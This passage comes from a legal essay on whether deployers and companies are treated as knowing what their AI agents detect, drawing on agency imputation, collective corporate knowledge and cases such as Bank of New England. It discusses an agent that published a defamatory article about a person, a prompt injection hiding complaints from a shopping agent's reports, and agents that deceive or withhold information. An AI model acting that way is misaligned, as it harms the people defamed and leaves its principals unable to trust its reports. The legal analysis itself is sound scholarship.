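Whether the operator counts as knowing about the article after publication depends on a few facts that only the operator knows. If they read the article, they knew. If they guessed that the agent had smeared someone and avoided the blog for that reason, they were willfully blind. If they saw the agent's report of negative feedback, assumed it was the usual grumbling about AI-written code, and moved on, they neither knew nor were willfully blind, even though reading the blog would have taken a few minutes. "You should act more professional" is consistent with all three possibilities. A plaintiff would have to work out which was true from records and testimony, the usual way to prove in court what someone knew.

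The retailer fares better. No human read the sub-agent's warning, thought the seller's pictures were probably unlawful, or arranged not to find out. The retailer might still owe ordinary copyright damages, or compensation under New York's advertising law, because neither depends on knowledge. On this view it would not owe the extra damages that do depend on knowledge, though many American courts also treat reckless disregard as willful copyright infringement. None of the staff would be guilty of knowingly possessing illegal pictures before someone found out. The answer would change if a manager who already distrusted the seller had told the agents to leave complaints out of their reports. Without something like that, the warning leaves the retailer in the same position as if its agent had never looked into the seller.

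## The view that a principal knows what its agent detected

Suppose the retailer had asked a human buyer to find the 500 images, and she had written the same note about complaints and left it in a drawer. In a civil lawsuit over the images, most American courts would treat the retailer as knowing about the complaints, even if nobody else at the company had seen the note. Some scholars think the same rule should apply to AI agents, so that the principal is treated as knowing whatever the agent detected.

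The rule for human agents is imputation. Its standard American statement is section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law for which DeMott was the chief drafter. Under that section, a principal is treated as having notice of a fact that an agent knows or has reason to know if the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal, whether or not the agent passed it on. The rule does not apply when the agent acts against the principal or owes someone else a duty of secrecy, as when a lawyer learned the fact from a different client.

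### The lien and the forgery

DeMott explains the rule with two invented deals. In the first, an art collector called Isabella hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded lien on the property, a claim against it that doesn't appear in the public records. He doesn't tell Isabella, and she buys the land. Courts impute Bernard's knowledge to her, so she takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it.

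Without imputation, Maisie might have no remedy, because she wasn't a party to the sale and Bernard owed her nothing. Her mistake in not recording the lien wouldn't hurt her if Isabella had known about the lien personally, and it's hard to see why it should matter more when only Isabella's agent knew.

The second deal is the sale of the forged Vermeer, this time through an agent. Bernard, selling for Isabella, tells the buyer, Junius, that the painting is genuine. Bernard knows it is forged, but Isabella doesn't. Imputation makes her liable for fraud along with him. Junius could sue Bernard even without imputation, but Isabella may have more money, and only she can take back the painting and refund the price.

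The photographers and models in the retailer's case are in roughly Maisie's position. They had no dealings with the buyer or its agent, and they have rights in what the agent bought.

Knowledge is imputed only from agent to principal. If Isabella knows about the forgery and her agent Bernard doesn't, Bernard isn't liable for fraud. Isabella may be liable for using an innocent person to mislead Junius. DeMott compares this to showing Junius a published catalog that Isabella knows is wrong.

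### Why the agent's silence doesn't help the principal

Older writers justified imputation in two ways. Some, including Oliver Wendell Holmes, treated principal and agent as one person in law. That doesn't explain why the agent is never deemed to know what the principal knows. Others, following Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century judge and scholar, presumed that agents do their duty and tell their principals what they learn. Agents often do, but courts impute the knowledge even when the principal can prove that the agent said nothing.

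DeMott starts instead from the observation that these cases are usually about facts the principal would prefer not to hear. Bernard may keep quiet because he gets his commission only if the sale goes through. He may also have gathered that Isabella doesn't want to know about liens and forgeries. Isabella chose Bernard, wrote his instructions and decided how to pay him, so his silence is a predictable result of arrangements that she controls. If ignorance protected her, she could deal on what DeMott calls a "heads I win, tails you lose" basis, keeping the profit when nobody discovered the problem and blaming Bernard when somebody did.

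Maisie and Junius could rarely prove that Isabella and Bernard had an understanding of this kind, and imputation means they don't have to. The rule also gives principals a reason to choose and supervise agents carefully and to set up systems that get bad news to the right person. DeMott accepts that the rule will sometimes be unfair to a principal who took every reasonable precaution. She thinks this is justified because the rule is simpler to apply than one based on fault.

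Which justification is right matters for AI agents. Software has no legal duty to tell its user anything, so Story's presumption gives no reason to impute to the user what the software detects. DeMott's argument applies much better, because a deployer also writes the agent's instructions and decides what the agent will report, and can even tell it in writing not to report complaints.

### Sawdust and skipped inspections

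Imputation covers what the agent has "reason to know" as well as what it knows. In a variation on the land deal, the seller's agent, Dora, notices piles of sawdust around a building's foundation. She knows that sawdust can mean termites, but she doesn't want to delay the sale, so she looks no further. Dora has reason to know that the building probably has termites, and a court would impute that knowledge to her principal, Henry. If courts imputed only what agents knew, agents would have an incentive to ignore signs like the sawdust.

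Now suppose Dora never visits the building. She has seen no evidence of termites, so she has no knowledge to impute to Henry. At most she "should have known", and Henry is responsible for that only if he owed the buyer an inspection and relied on Dora to do it.

Other versions of the rule are broader or narrower. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal*, part of a collection of rules for international commerce, also attributes to the principal what the agent "ought to have known". Under Washington State's law on real estate brokers, which PocketLaw's *Imputed knowledge and notice* reproduces as amended in 2013, a client isn't deemed to know facts that only the broker knows, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. So imputation isn't a logical consequence of using an agent, and legislators who dislike its results can change it.

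In the retailer's case, the American rule treats the note in the log like the sawdust. If no sub-agent had looked into the seller at all, the photographers could not rely on imputation and would have to argue that the retailer had a duty to check.

### The agent who works against the principal

If Henry bribes Bernard to hide Maisie's lien from Isabella, courts don't impute Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, even though he is her agent. DeMott explains this exception in terms of control. Isabella created the incentive when Bernard keeps quiet to earn his commission, but not when he does it for Henry's bribe.

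The exception is narrow in the United States. It doesn't apply when the agent has mixed motives. It also doesn't protect a principal against someone the agent defrauded while appearing to act for the principal, so Isabella is still liable to Junius if Bernard was secretly working with the forger. She loses the exception's protection if she learns what happened and keeps the benefit.

Prompt injection is a close equivalent of the bribe for AI agents. Someone hides text in a web page, and an agent that reads the page treats the text as an instruction. If the image seller had planted a line telling shopping agents to leave complaints out of their reports, the retailer would have a good argument that the seller caused the omission. The retailer would lose that argument if it found out and kept using the pictures. If the agent left out the complaints because the retailer had told it to finish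 by Friday at the lowest price, the case would look like that of Bernard and his commission.

### What it takes for a machine to know something

In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, proposed extending imputation to software. They asked when we can say that an artificial agent knows something, and when we can attribute that knowledge to its principal. They developed their answer in a 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

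Their starting point is how people talk. If a stranger asks whether you know the time, you say yes and then reach for your phone. You didn't have the time in your head, but you could get it at once and use it. Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out four conditions based on this idea. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

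1. The proposition is true.
2. The agent has ready access to the information in it.
3. The agent can use the information to do its job.
4. The agent got access to the information through a reliable process.

On this account, Amazon's website knows your shipping address if the address is correct, the site can look it up without an enormous computation and use it to send you books, and it got the address from a working form rather than from a glitch that happened to produce the right one.

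The retailer's log contains two propositions that are easy to confuse, and they do very differently on the test.

| Condition | "People have complained that this seller takes pictures without consent" | "The seller took these particular pictures without consent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Yes. | Yes for some of the 500, but nobody has worked out which. |
| Ready access | Yes for the sub-agent that wrote the note. The one that paid had access only if the software passed it the note or let it search the log. | No. Someone would have had to match complaints to pictures or question the seller. |
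| Usable | Yes, if the sub-agent's job included vetting sellers. If it only compared prices, the note was of no use to it. | It would have been, if any sub-agent had had it. |
| Reliable process | Yes, if the sub-agent read real complaints on real web pages. No, if the model made them up and happened to be right. | Doubtful. Some complaints are mistaken or malicious. |

So the vetting sub-agent knew about the complaints but not the wrong. To get from the complaints to the wrong, a court would need the "reason to know" part of imputation, which isn't among the four conditions. The court would ask whether a reasonable buyer who had read the complaints would have inferred that the pictures were probably unlawful. That depends on how many complaints there were and how detailed they were.

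A court that followed the Restatement closely would not need to find that the paying subagent knew anything. If an agent properly appoints a subagent, the subagent is also an agent of the principal, so a vetting subagent's knowledge is imputed directly to the retailer. Combining fragments of knowledge that several agents hold, when each fragment means little alone, is a different and more controversial step.

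### Whether software can be an agent in law

The obvious problem with this view is that the Restatement doesn't regard software as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The commentary adds that a computer can't be an agent because it isn't a person.

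In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Seng and Tan (2021) defend this position by arguing that software is an instrument and that the law of instruments already gives sensible results. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a store, with the owner paying later. The owner has to pay for the beer, but the dog is the means of buying it, not the owner's agent. In the same way, a garage makes a contract through its ticket machine. If an instrument causes harm, the injured person can sue its user for carelessness in choosing, testing or monitoring it.

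Treating an AI agent as an instrument works well for acts and less well for knowledge. Suppose a fish shop's freezer fails overnight, the thermometer records the failure, and the shop sells the fish in the morning. We would ask whether the shop should have checked the thermometer, not whether the thermometer's knowledge passed to the shop. If an AI agent is an instrument, its log is like the thermometer's record, only much longer, and the retailer is liable only if it had a duty to read the log. The Ninth Circuit's statement that Perplexity's shopping assistant is a tool supports this view, although the court was interpreting one computer-crime statute.

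One reply from defenders of imputation is that the sub-agent, unlike a thermometer, read complaints in ordinary English, recognized that they mattered and wrote a warning. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, questions whether it makes sense to put autonomous robots in the same legal category as hammers. Seng and Tan answered this kind of point by saying that existing systems had no real autonomy and acted only within their programming. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, thinks it is no longer accurate to describe AI agents as programmed machines, since the agents can deceive people and strategically withhold information. But Seng and Tan's main argument doesn't depend on the state of the technology, because they hold that even a conscious machine couldn't be a legal agent until the law made it a person.

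A better reply is that imputation doesn't require the machine to be a person. Agency law has never required agents to have full legal capacity. A child can make a contract that binds her parent even though she couldn't bind herself, and Chopra and White suggested that software could likewise have authority to make contracts without legal personality. Seng and Tan object that the child must at least understand and consent to what she is doing. Daniel Gervais and John Nay avoid the question by separating a machine's status from the attribution of responsibility. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they describe the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target".

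A court could therefore ask whether the reasons for imputation apply, instead of whether software is an agent. DeMott's reasons mostly do, because the retailer chose the agent, wrote its goal, controlled what it reported and would have kept the benefit if nobody had complained. A court that accepted this would be extending imputation by analogy and would have to say so, because the existing rule doesn't cover the case.

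### Weights, working text and logs

The condition of ready access is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent can hold information in its weights, its working text or its log.

The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer sets by training the model. If a news story about the image seller was in the training data, the model may recall it when asked about the seller by name but not when the question comes up some other way. Nobody can look the story up in the weights as they would in a database. The working text is what the model has in front of it at a particular step, such as its instructions, the pages it has fetched and its own reasoning. Facts are most accessible there, though the model may still fail to use them. When the working text gets too long, the software usually shortens or summarizes it. The log may keep everything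 for years, and a person can search it in seconds, but the model can't use it unless the software feeds it back. How easy a fact was to reach is a large question of its own, and Perrier (2025) proposes a formal way to measure what a company knows.

When American courts decide whether to charge a principal with an agent's knowledge, they mostly don't consider where the agent learned it, on the theory that "the mind of the agent cannot be divided into compartments". English courts have considered it. In an 1884 case, a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral that somebody had a claim on some of the company's shares, and the court refused to charge the company with his knowledge because he wasn't there on company business. If courts applied the American rule to an AI model's weights, they would charge every deployer with whatever its model had absorbed in training, which could include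 much of the public internet. The English rule would be more sensible for AI agents, since it would limit the deployer's knowledge to what the agent found while doing the deployer's work.

Courts also don't impute facts that the agent has forgotten. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), New York's highest court declined to charge the university with its attorney's knowledge of an earlier mortgage, because he had handled so many similar transactions that he probably didn't remember it. Other courts presume that an agent remembers what he learned recently. DeMott prefers this presumption, because people find it convenient to forget bad facts. A complaint that an AI agent read last year, in a session that has since ended, looks forgotten in this sense, even if it is still in the log. The retailer's sub-agent wrote its note during the same job as the payment, so the presumption would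 work against the retailer.

Kolt writes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know", and calls this an open scientific question. He cites an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. So the complaints may still have influenced a model whose written reasoning doesn't mention them. A model can also write a confident warning about a seller with no basis, or read a genuine warning and carry on as if it hadn't.

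"Reason to know" makes this less of a problem than it seems. The test is what a reasonable person would have inferred from the sawdust, so nobody has to find out what Dora thought when she saw it. Similarly, a court could ask what a reasonable buyer would have inferred from the complaints that reached the agent's working text. That test would also exclude invented warnings, because they correspond to no fact that the agent came across.

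The test does have a drawback. An agent may read thousands of pages in an afternoon, while a human buyer might read twenty. A court that charges the deployer with every inference a reasonable person would draw from all those pages is demanding much more than imputation required of Henry. A defender of imputation can limit the rule to facts material to the agent's job, as section 5.03 does, and perhaps to facts the agent singled out, as the retailer's sub-agent did by writing a note. But the second limit would benefit deployers whose agents don't take notes.

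### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a leading case on what a party knew when software made the deal, Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach. In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine made a mistake with its own systems that disabled the program normally supplying it with orders at market prices. Its platform then forced some customers trading with borrowed funds to buy ether at whatever price was available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

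Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew that the other side was trading by mistake. But no human at B2C2 was involved when the trades happened. The majority therefore asked whether Maxime Boonen, who had programmed B2C2's software, had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept that price, and whether he had meant to take advantage. They concluded that he hadn't, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

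Looking to the programmer made sense because B2C2's software was deterministic: the same inputs always produced the same output. In effect, Boonen had decided in advance what the software would do. The trial judge expected the law to develop as computers replaced human actions, especially where an AI could be said to have a mind of its own.

The approach works badly in the retailer's case. The engineers who trained the model and the employee who wrote its instructions had never heard of the seller. On *Quoine*'s reasoning, nobody whose mind counted knew about the complaints, even though the agent found them and wrote them down before paying. A court that looked only at the people who set up the agent would ignore everything the agent learned afterward, which may be nearly everything relevant when an agent does its own research. Still, courts know how to question a programmer, and the majority's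 approach would catch an employee who wrote instructions expecting the agent to buy from thieves.

### What the UN's model law leaves open

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under the model law, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

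Under a separate provision, the other party can't rely on the system's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. This is close to the question in *Quoine*, but the provision doesn't settle whose knowledge counts when the other party was also using software.

The model law attributes a system's actions but has no rule for attributing what the system detected. Under it, the retailer would be a party to the purchase, which nobody disputes, and national law would decide whether the retailer knew about the complaints. The model law also deals with contracts, so it does not help a photographer who had no contract with the retailer. UNCITRAL was just as cautious in a 2005 convention. Seng and Tan quote an explanatory note warning readers not to treat the convention's provision on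 automated systems as giving rights and obligations to computers.

### What agency scholars object to

Several scholars who think agency law is useful for understanding AI agents oppose applying it to them directly. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that we shouldn't try to manage them with incentives and penalties designed for people. They use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent. That seems right as advice to engineers, but it doesn't tell a court what to do when a warning has already gone unread. Liability may also support the engineering approach, since a deployer who will be liable for undelivered warnings has a reason to demand software that delivers them. Engineers have work to do here, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that the computer-science view of agents has gaps on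 disclosure and loyalty.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, objects that an AI system has no reputation or property to lose, so liability can't discipline it as it does a human agent. This matters less for imputation than for other parts of agency law, because imputation puts pressure on the principal. The paper's other main objection, which is more serious, is that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an agent does, so its loyalty is always divided and it is unclear who the principal is. DeMott's argument assumes that Isabella controls the conditions under which Bernard keeps quiet. If a shopping agent hides complaints because its developer takes a commission from sellers, the deployer has much less control, and the case starts to resemble Henry's bribe. A court could then reasonably refuse to impute the agent's knowledge to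 the deployer and let the victim pursue the developer.

An older article, *Machines Without Principals*, makes a related point about HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It argues that an agent that defies its principal and goes its own way is no longer an agent in any ordinary legal sense. This is true of HAL, but most misbehaving AI agents use means that nobody approved to pursue the goal they were given, much as Bernard did when he got Isabella her land.

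Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete framework in advance for a technology this general, and that courts should update agency law step by step. Imputation is a fair test of that idea. Agency law's rules on forgotten facts and bribed agents are quite helpful, but its definition of an agent is an obstacle.

### The operator and the retailer again

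Imputation would eliminate most of the argument about who read what in the case of the agent that published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh. The agent wrote the article and put it online, so it had ready access to the text and to the fact that it was published. The operator would therefore count as knowing about the article from the moment it appeared, even if they never opened the blog. The exception for agents acting against the principal wouldn't help the operator much, since they had told the agent to blog often and ran it with a character file that included "Don't stand down".

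It is less clear that the operator would count as knowing that parts of the article were false. A human writer who invents a detail usually knows it is invented, but a language model can produce invented and true details in the same way, with nothing in its working text to distinguish them. A plaintiff could still argue that nothing the agent had found about Shambaugh supported the false statement. That lack of support would show reason to know that the statement was baseless, which may be enough for some defamation claims but not for others.

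The retailer does much worse under this view than if only human awareness counts. A court would treat it as having known of the complaints from the time the sub-agent wrote the note, which was before the payment. If the complaints were detailed enough, the court would also find that the retailer had reason to know that some of the pictures were unlawful. In a copyright case, the retailer could then hardly claim the reduced damages available to infringers who had no reason to believe they were infringing, and it would face some risk of the higher award for willful infringement. Exemplary damages under New York's advertising law would be harder to win, because the statute uses the word "knowingly" and the agent knew only of complaints.

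None of this would make the head of marketing a criminal. Imputation concerns the principal's legal relations with outsiders, and it attributes the agent's knowledge to the retailer, not to its staff. Defenders can consistently say that, for the purpose of paying the photographers, the company knew even though no human being there did.

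## The view that a company knows what its parts know together

Imputation applies to each agent's knowledge separately. The retailer that bought 500 images is deemed to know about the complaints because one sub-agent read them and wrote a note. But a warning can also be split among several agents, each holding a piece that looks harmless on its own. No single agent then knows enough for imputation to help the victim. Some judges and scholars would combine the pieces and treat the company as knowing all of them together.

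The problem goes back to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court held that a company could be guilty of a crime because of what its employees did and knew. The railroad had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner, and an employee who managed freight traffic had arranged them, so it was easy to say who knew. Elliott points out in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that under this rule, managers who wanted to break the law safely could divide the work so that no employee knew enough to be guilty. Most large companies don't have to plan this, because information scatters by itself in a big organization, as Diamantis (2019) observes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*.

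### The cash withdrawals

The leading case on adding up knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). James McDonough withdrew large sums in cash from one of the bank's branches several times a month. Federal regulations required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough asked for a few blank checks, made each one out to cash for between $5,000 and $9,000, and handed them all to one teller, who gave him more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

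Prosecutors charged the bank with willfully failing to file the reports. They also charged McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The bank argued that the regulation hadn't given fair warning that several checks, each under the limit, counted as one reportable transaction. The court disagreed, because the regulation defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash, and there had been only one transfer each time.

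According to the opinion, McDonough dealt with a single teller in a single visit each time, so anyone who served him knew how much cash he was taking, though the employees may have known only part of the reporting rule. Elliott instead describes him as using a different teller for each transaction, so that nobody saw the total, which would make the case a perfect illustration of scattered knowledge.

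Some employees seem to have known all of it. The head tellers, who shared responsibility for the reports with the branch managers, knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to file. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her, and that Murphy had once deliberately not filed because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo to branch managers and head tellers and the instructions on the back of the form both explained that several transactions in one day could add up to a reportable one. Employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was splitting his checks to avoid a report.

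The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers but convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. The bank was therefore guilty of a willful crime, although the jury had convicted no individual of taking part in it.

### What the jury heard

The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job, which is ordinary imputation. She added that the bank's knowledge was also "the totality of what all of the employees know", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

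The crime also required willfulness, on which she instructed the jurors differently. They could find it if an employee had willfully failed to file, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. To assess the bank's indifference, they were to consider what it had done to teach its employees the law, whether it checked that they followed it, and how it reacted when it learned of problems.

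On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction on knowledge invited the jury to convict it for having a poor communications network. Judge Hugh Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge along with work, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of the pieces. He relied on a 1974 case in which a judge had refused to let a trucking company claim innocence because no single employee had all the information. He thought the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" for a bank organized like this one.

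To convict the bank, the jury had to find willfulness as well as combined knowledge, though people often cite the case as if combined knowledge had been enough. The willfulness could be an employee's, or it could lie in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty. There was evidence of both, and the court could probably have upheld the verdict on Murphy's knowledge and conduct alone, whatever the jury thought of her.

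Flagrant indifference also depends on the company having a specific legal duty. A bank that must report large withdrawals but doesn't train its tellers to do so is neglecting a known duty. A retailer that buys pictures has no such duty to report on its sellers, and it's hard to see what it could be flagrantly indifferent to, except the general risk of buying something unlawful.

### The refusal in the SAIC case

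The most careful rejection of the doctrine is a civil decision by the D.C. Circuit (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) for advice about recycling slightly radioactive materials. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in recycling them, and one of its vice presidents was on the board of a trade association that campaigned on the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover triple damages from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A jury found against SAIC, which would have owed about $6.5 million, including penalties.

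The appeals court set aside the False Claims Act verdict because the trial judge had told the jurors to combine what SAIC's employees and agents knew into "one collective pool of information". Under that instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no individual had known about both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges thought this amounted to liability for negligence. They left in place the verdict for breach of contract, which doesn't depend on what a company knew.

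The government had relied on *Bank of New England*. The D.C. Circuit answered that the False Claims Act already covers companies that keep their departments apart, because it defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If SAIC's structure had prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government could try to prove that the structure was reckless. That is a good answer for a statute with such a definition, but not for one that uses only the word "knowingly".

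The D.C. Circuit also said that the guilty intent in *Bank of New England* had depended on specific employees. This is a doubtful description of the jury instructions, which allowed jurors to convict on the bank's indifference instead. But it is a fair description of the evidence, and that may be why so many later courts have praised or distinguished the case without deciding whether a company can be guilty when everyone in it is innocent.

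### A pipeline explosion

In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. Prosecutors charged the company, and no individual, with knowingly and willfully violating pipeline safety rules. The judge allowed the jury to consider the employees' collective knowledge, and in 2016 the jury convicted PG&E on five of the safety counts and of obstructing the investigation. Diamantis's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* cites a commentator who called this the first adjudicated case in decades in which a company was convicted of a knowing and willful offense on a theory of collective intent.

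PG&E's duties help to explain the result. The safety rules required the company to gather and combine its pipeline data to find weaknesses. A company with a legal duty to combine its records can't easily defend itself by saying that they were in different offices. The prosecution is therefore a stronger precedent against other heavily regulated companies than against a retailer whose only relevant duty is not to buy unlawful pictures.

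### Whose lie is a company's lie?

Courts have had a similar argument about whether a company can commit securities fraud when none of its employees has. Suppose a company announces that a product is selling well, but one of its accountants knows that it isn't. Investors who sue must show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless about the truth. If the spokesman believed the announcement and the accountant never heard about it, neither of them committed fraud.

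In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for the required state of mind in the officials who made, approved or contributed to the statement, and refused to pool the knowledge of all employees. The Second Circuit was more generous to investors in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), holding that they can sometimes show a company's intent without showing that of any particular person. Writing for the Seventh Circuit the same year, Posner gave an example: if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, we could infer fraud without knowing who was responsible. The Sixth Circuit took a middle position in 2014, listing the people whose state of mind may count, including senior managers who tolerated the false statement.

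Posner suspects fraud in his example because such a dramatic announcement must have gone past somebody who knew it was false, not because the company's employees knew enough between them. The investors don't have to name the liar at an early stage of the case, but there must be one. Even the more generous courts mostly don't say that a company can be found dishonest by combining what two honest employees knew. In a 2009 case about cigarette makers, the D.C. Circuit doubted whether a theory of collective intent was legally sound at all.

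### How much use the doctrine gets

Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted the doctrine, but Diamantis found only one court that had unambiguously endorsed it in more than three decades. Some of the difference presumably comes from counting passing remarks as endorsements. Both agree that courts seldom apply the doctrine, and it has clearly changed the result in very few cases.

In 2026, federal prosecutors can still ask for a jury instruction on collective knowledge, at least where no appeals court has rejected it for the statute in question, but they seem to treat it as a fallback. Under *New York Central*, one guilty employee is enough to convict the company, and under Justice Department policy, prosecutors are supposed to look for the individuals responsible. A prosecutor who finds one doesn't need to combine what several employees knew. Judges also get few chances to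 rule on the instruction, because most large corporate cases end in settlements in which the company admits what particular employees did.

AI agents could change this, because prosecutors who look for a guilty employee, as they usually do, will more often find none. They would then have to persuade a court to count what the software detected as the company's knowledge, which prosecutors did not have to do in *Bank of New England* or the PG&E case.

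### Careless or knowing

The main objection to the doctrine, and the one SAIC won on, is that it lets a plaintiff prove guilty knowledge from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", a phrase the D.C. Circuit borrowed from the Fourth Circuit. Elliott gives the example of a tax preparer whose employee files a false return while a colleague who knew it was false is out sick. If we add up what the two employees knew, the firm knowingly filed a false return, although the only thing that went wrong was the colleague's illness.

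A legislature that wanted to punish carelessness could have said so, probably with lower penalties. A federal judge in Pennsylvania also raised a practical worry, writing that charging a company with every bit of knowledge held by every employee "would likely paralyze" it.

Defenders of the doctrine reply that a company chooses how it is organized. It divides up the work because that is profitable, and this also divides up the knowledge. If a company can be guilty only when a single employee knew enough, then the bigger the company, the harder it is to convict, and managers who would rather not know something have a reason to keep the information divided among employees. Even if every employee is innocent and shouldn't be punished, the company may still have been run in a way that made the wrong likely.

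The reply is persuasive about a company that keeps its complaints department from talking to its buyers for years. It's much less persuasive about the flu, and the doctrine alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein tried to distinguish them by arguing that courts had added up employees' knowledge only where the company was willfully blind. Elliott finds this contradictory, since a company that already has the sum of its employees' knowledge can't be avoiding it. That seems a little too quick, because the dispute is about whether the company has that sum. But his objection does show that willful blindness is an awkward fit for an organization whose departments never talk and whose employees each did nothing to avoid the truth.

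Elliott's own solution comes from management cybernetics, which studies how organizations regulate themselves. A thermostat discards everything about the temperature except whether it is too high or too low. Companies also discard most of the information from their daily operations, because managers couldn't handle it all. Elliott would ask whether the company kept the information it needed to obey the law. The bank's reporting process didn't keep it, but the tax preparer could avoid being deemed to have known by showing that it normally passes such information on and that this case was an exception.

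### Information and knowledge

Diamantis thinks this view confuses information with knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars, you have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts up to get $4.94.

He applies this to two bank tellers at different branches. Each gives $5,500 to the same customer on the same day, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000. If the collective knowledge doctrine only collects facts, the bank knows about each withdrawal and the rule. But it doesn't necessarily know that it has to file a report, because somebody would have to notice that the customer is the same person, add the amounts and apply the rule. So the doctrine as judges usually state it achieves almost nothing. In practice, courts that apply it also treat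 the company as knowing the conclusion.

But any set of facts supports an endless number of conclusions, and a company can't be responsible for drawing all of them. If a team of AI sub-agents writes 1,000 notes during a job, there are 499,500 pairs of notes and about 166 million groups of three, any of which might support a conclusion that no single note does. Courts have to decide which conclusions count as the company's knowledge, and Diamantis complains that they have been doing so without admitting it.

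His "functional" test uses two considerations:

1. **Effort:** how much it would have cost the company to set up and run a system that collected the pieces, drew the conclusion and got it to somebody who could act on it.
2. **Obviousness:** whether similar companies process similar information in similar circumstances.

The cheaper and more usual the processing would have been, the more readily a court should find that the company knew. A national bank that fails to total one customer's withdrawals for a day would probably still count as knowing that they passed the reporting limit, because other banks use inexpensive software to do this. A small firm might not count as knowing something equally important if only an expensive investigation would have revealed it. Diamantis wrote mainly about crime, but thinks the test would work in civil cases with modest changes.

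Courts deciding whether someone was negligent also ask what a precaution would have cost and whether others in the same business take it, so Diamantis's test seems open to the same objection as the doctrine it would replace. He answers that criminal law has never used "knowledge" in the philosopher's sense and already extends the word to equally blameworthy states, such as willful blindness. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company that lacks a cheap and normal information system is as blameworthy as one that knew. Many people would say yes if a large company saved money by leaving out a safeguard all its competitors had. They would be less sure about a company whose system was somewhat worse than average. Because the test draws no clear line between these cases, it will make convictions hard to predict.

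In a 2020 article, *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis applied a related idea to algorithms. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, and they think he already knew it, just as other people know addresses they aren't currently thinking about. Diamantis argues that companies similarly think with their software, and that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Courts would then not have to ask whether an AI agent is a legal agent or has a mind of its own, because they would be considering only the company's mind.

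### Reading a company's mind from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, starts from the company's conduct rather than anyone's knowledge. Under her model, "systems intentionality", companies have no natural minds, so their states of mind consist in the systems, policies and practices they use. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains it with a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell that the cook means to bake a cake and knows the steps, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper adds the flour while secretly hoping the cake will fail.

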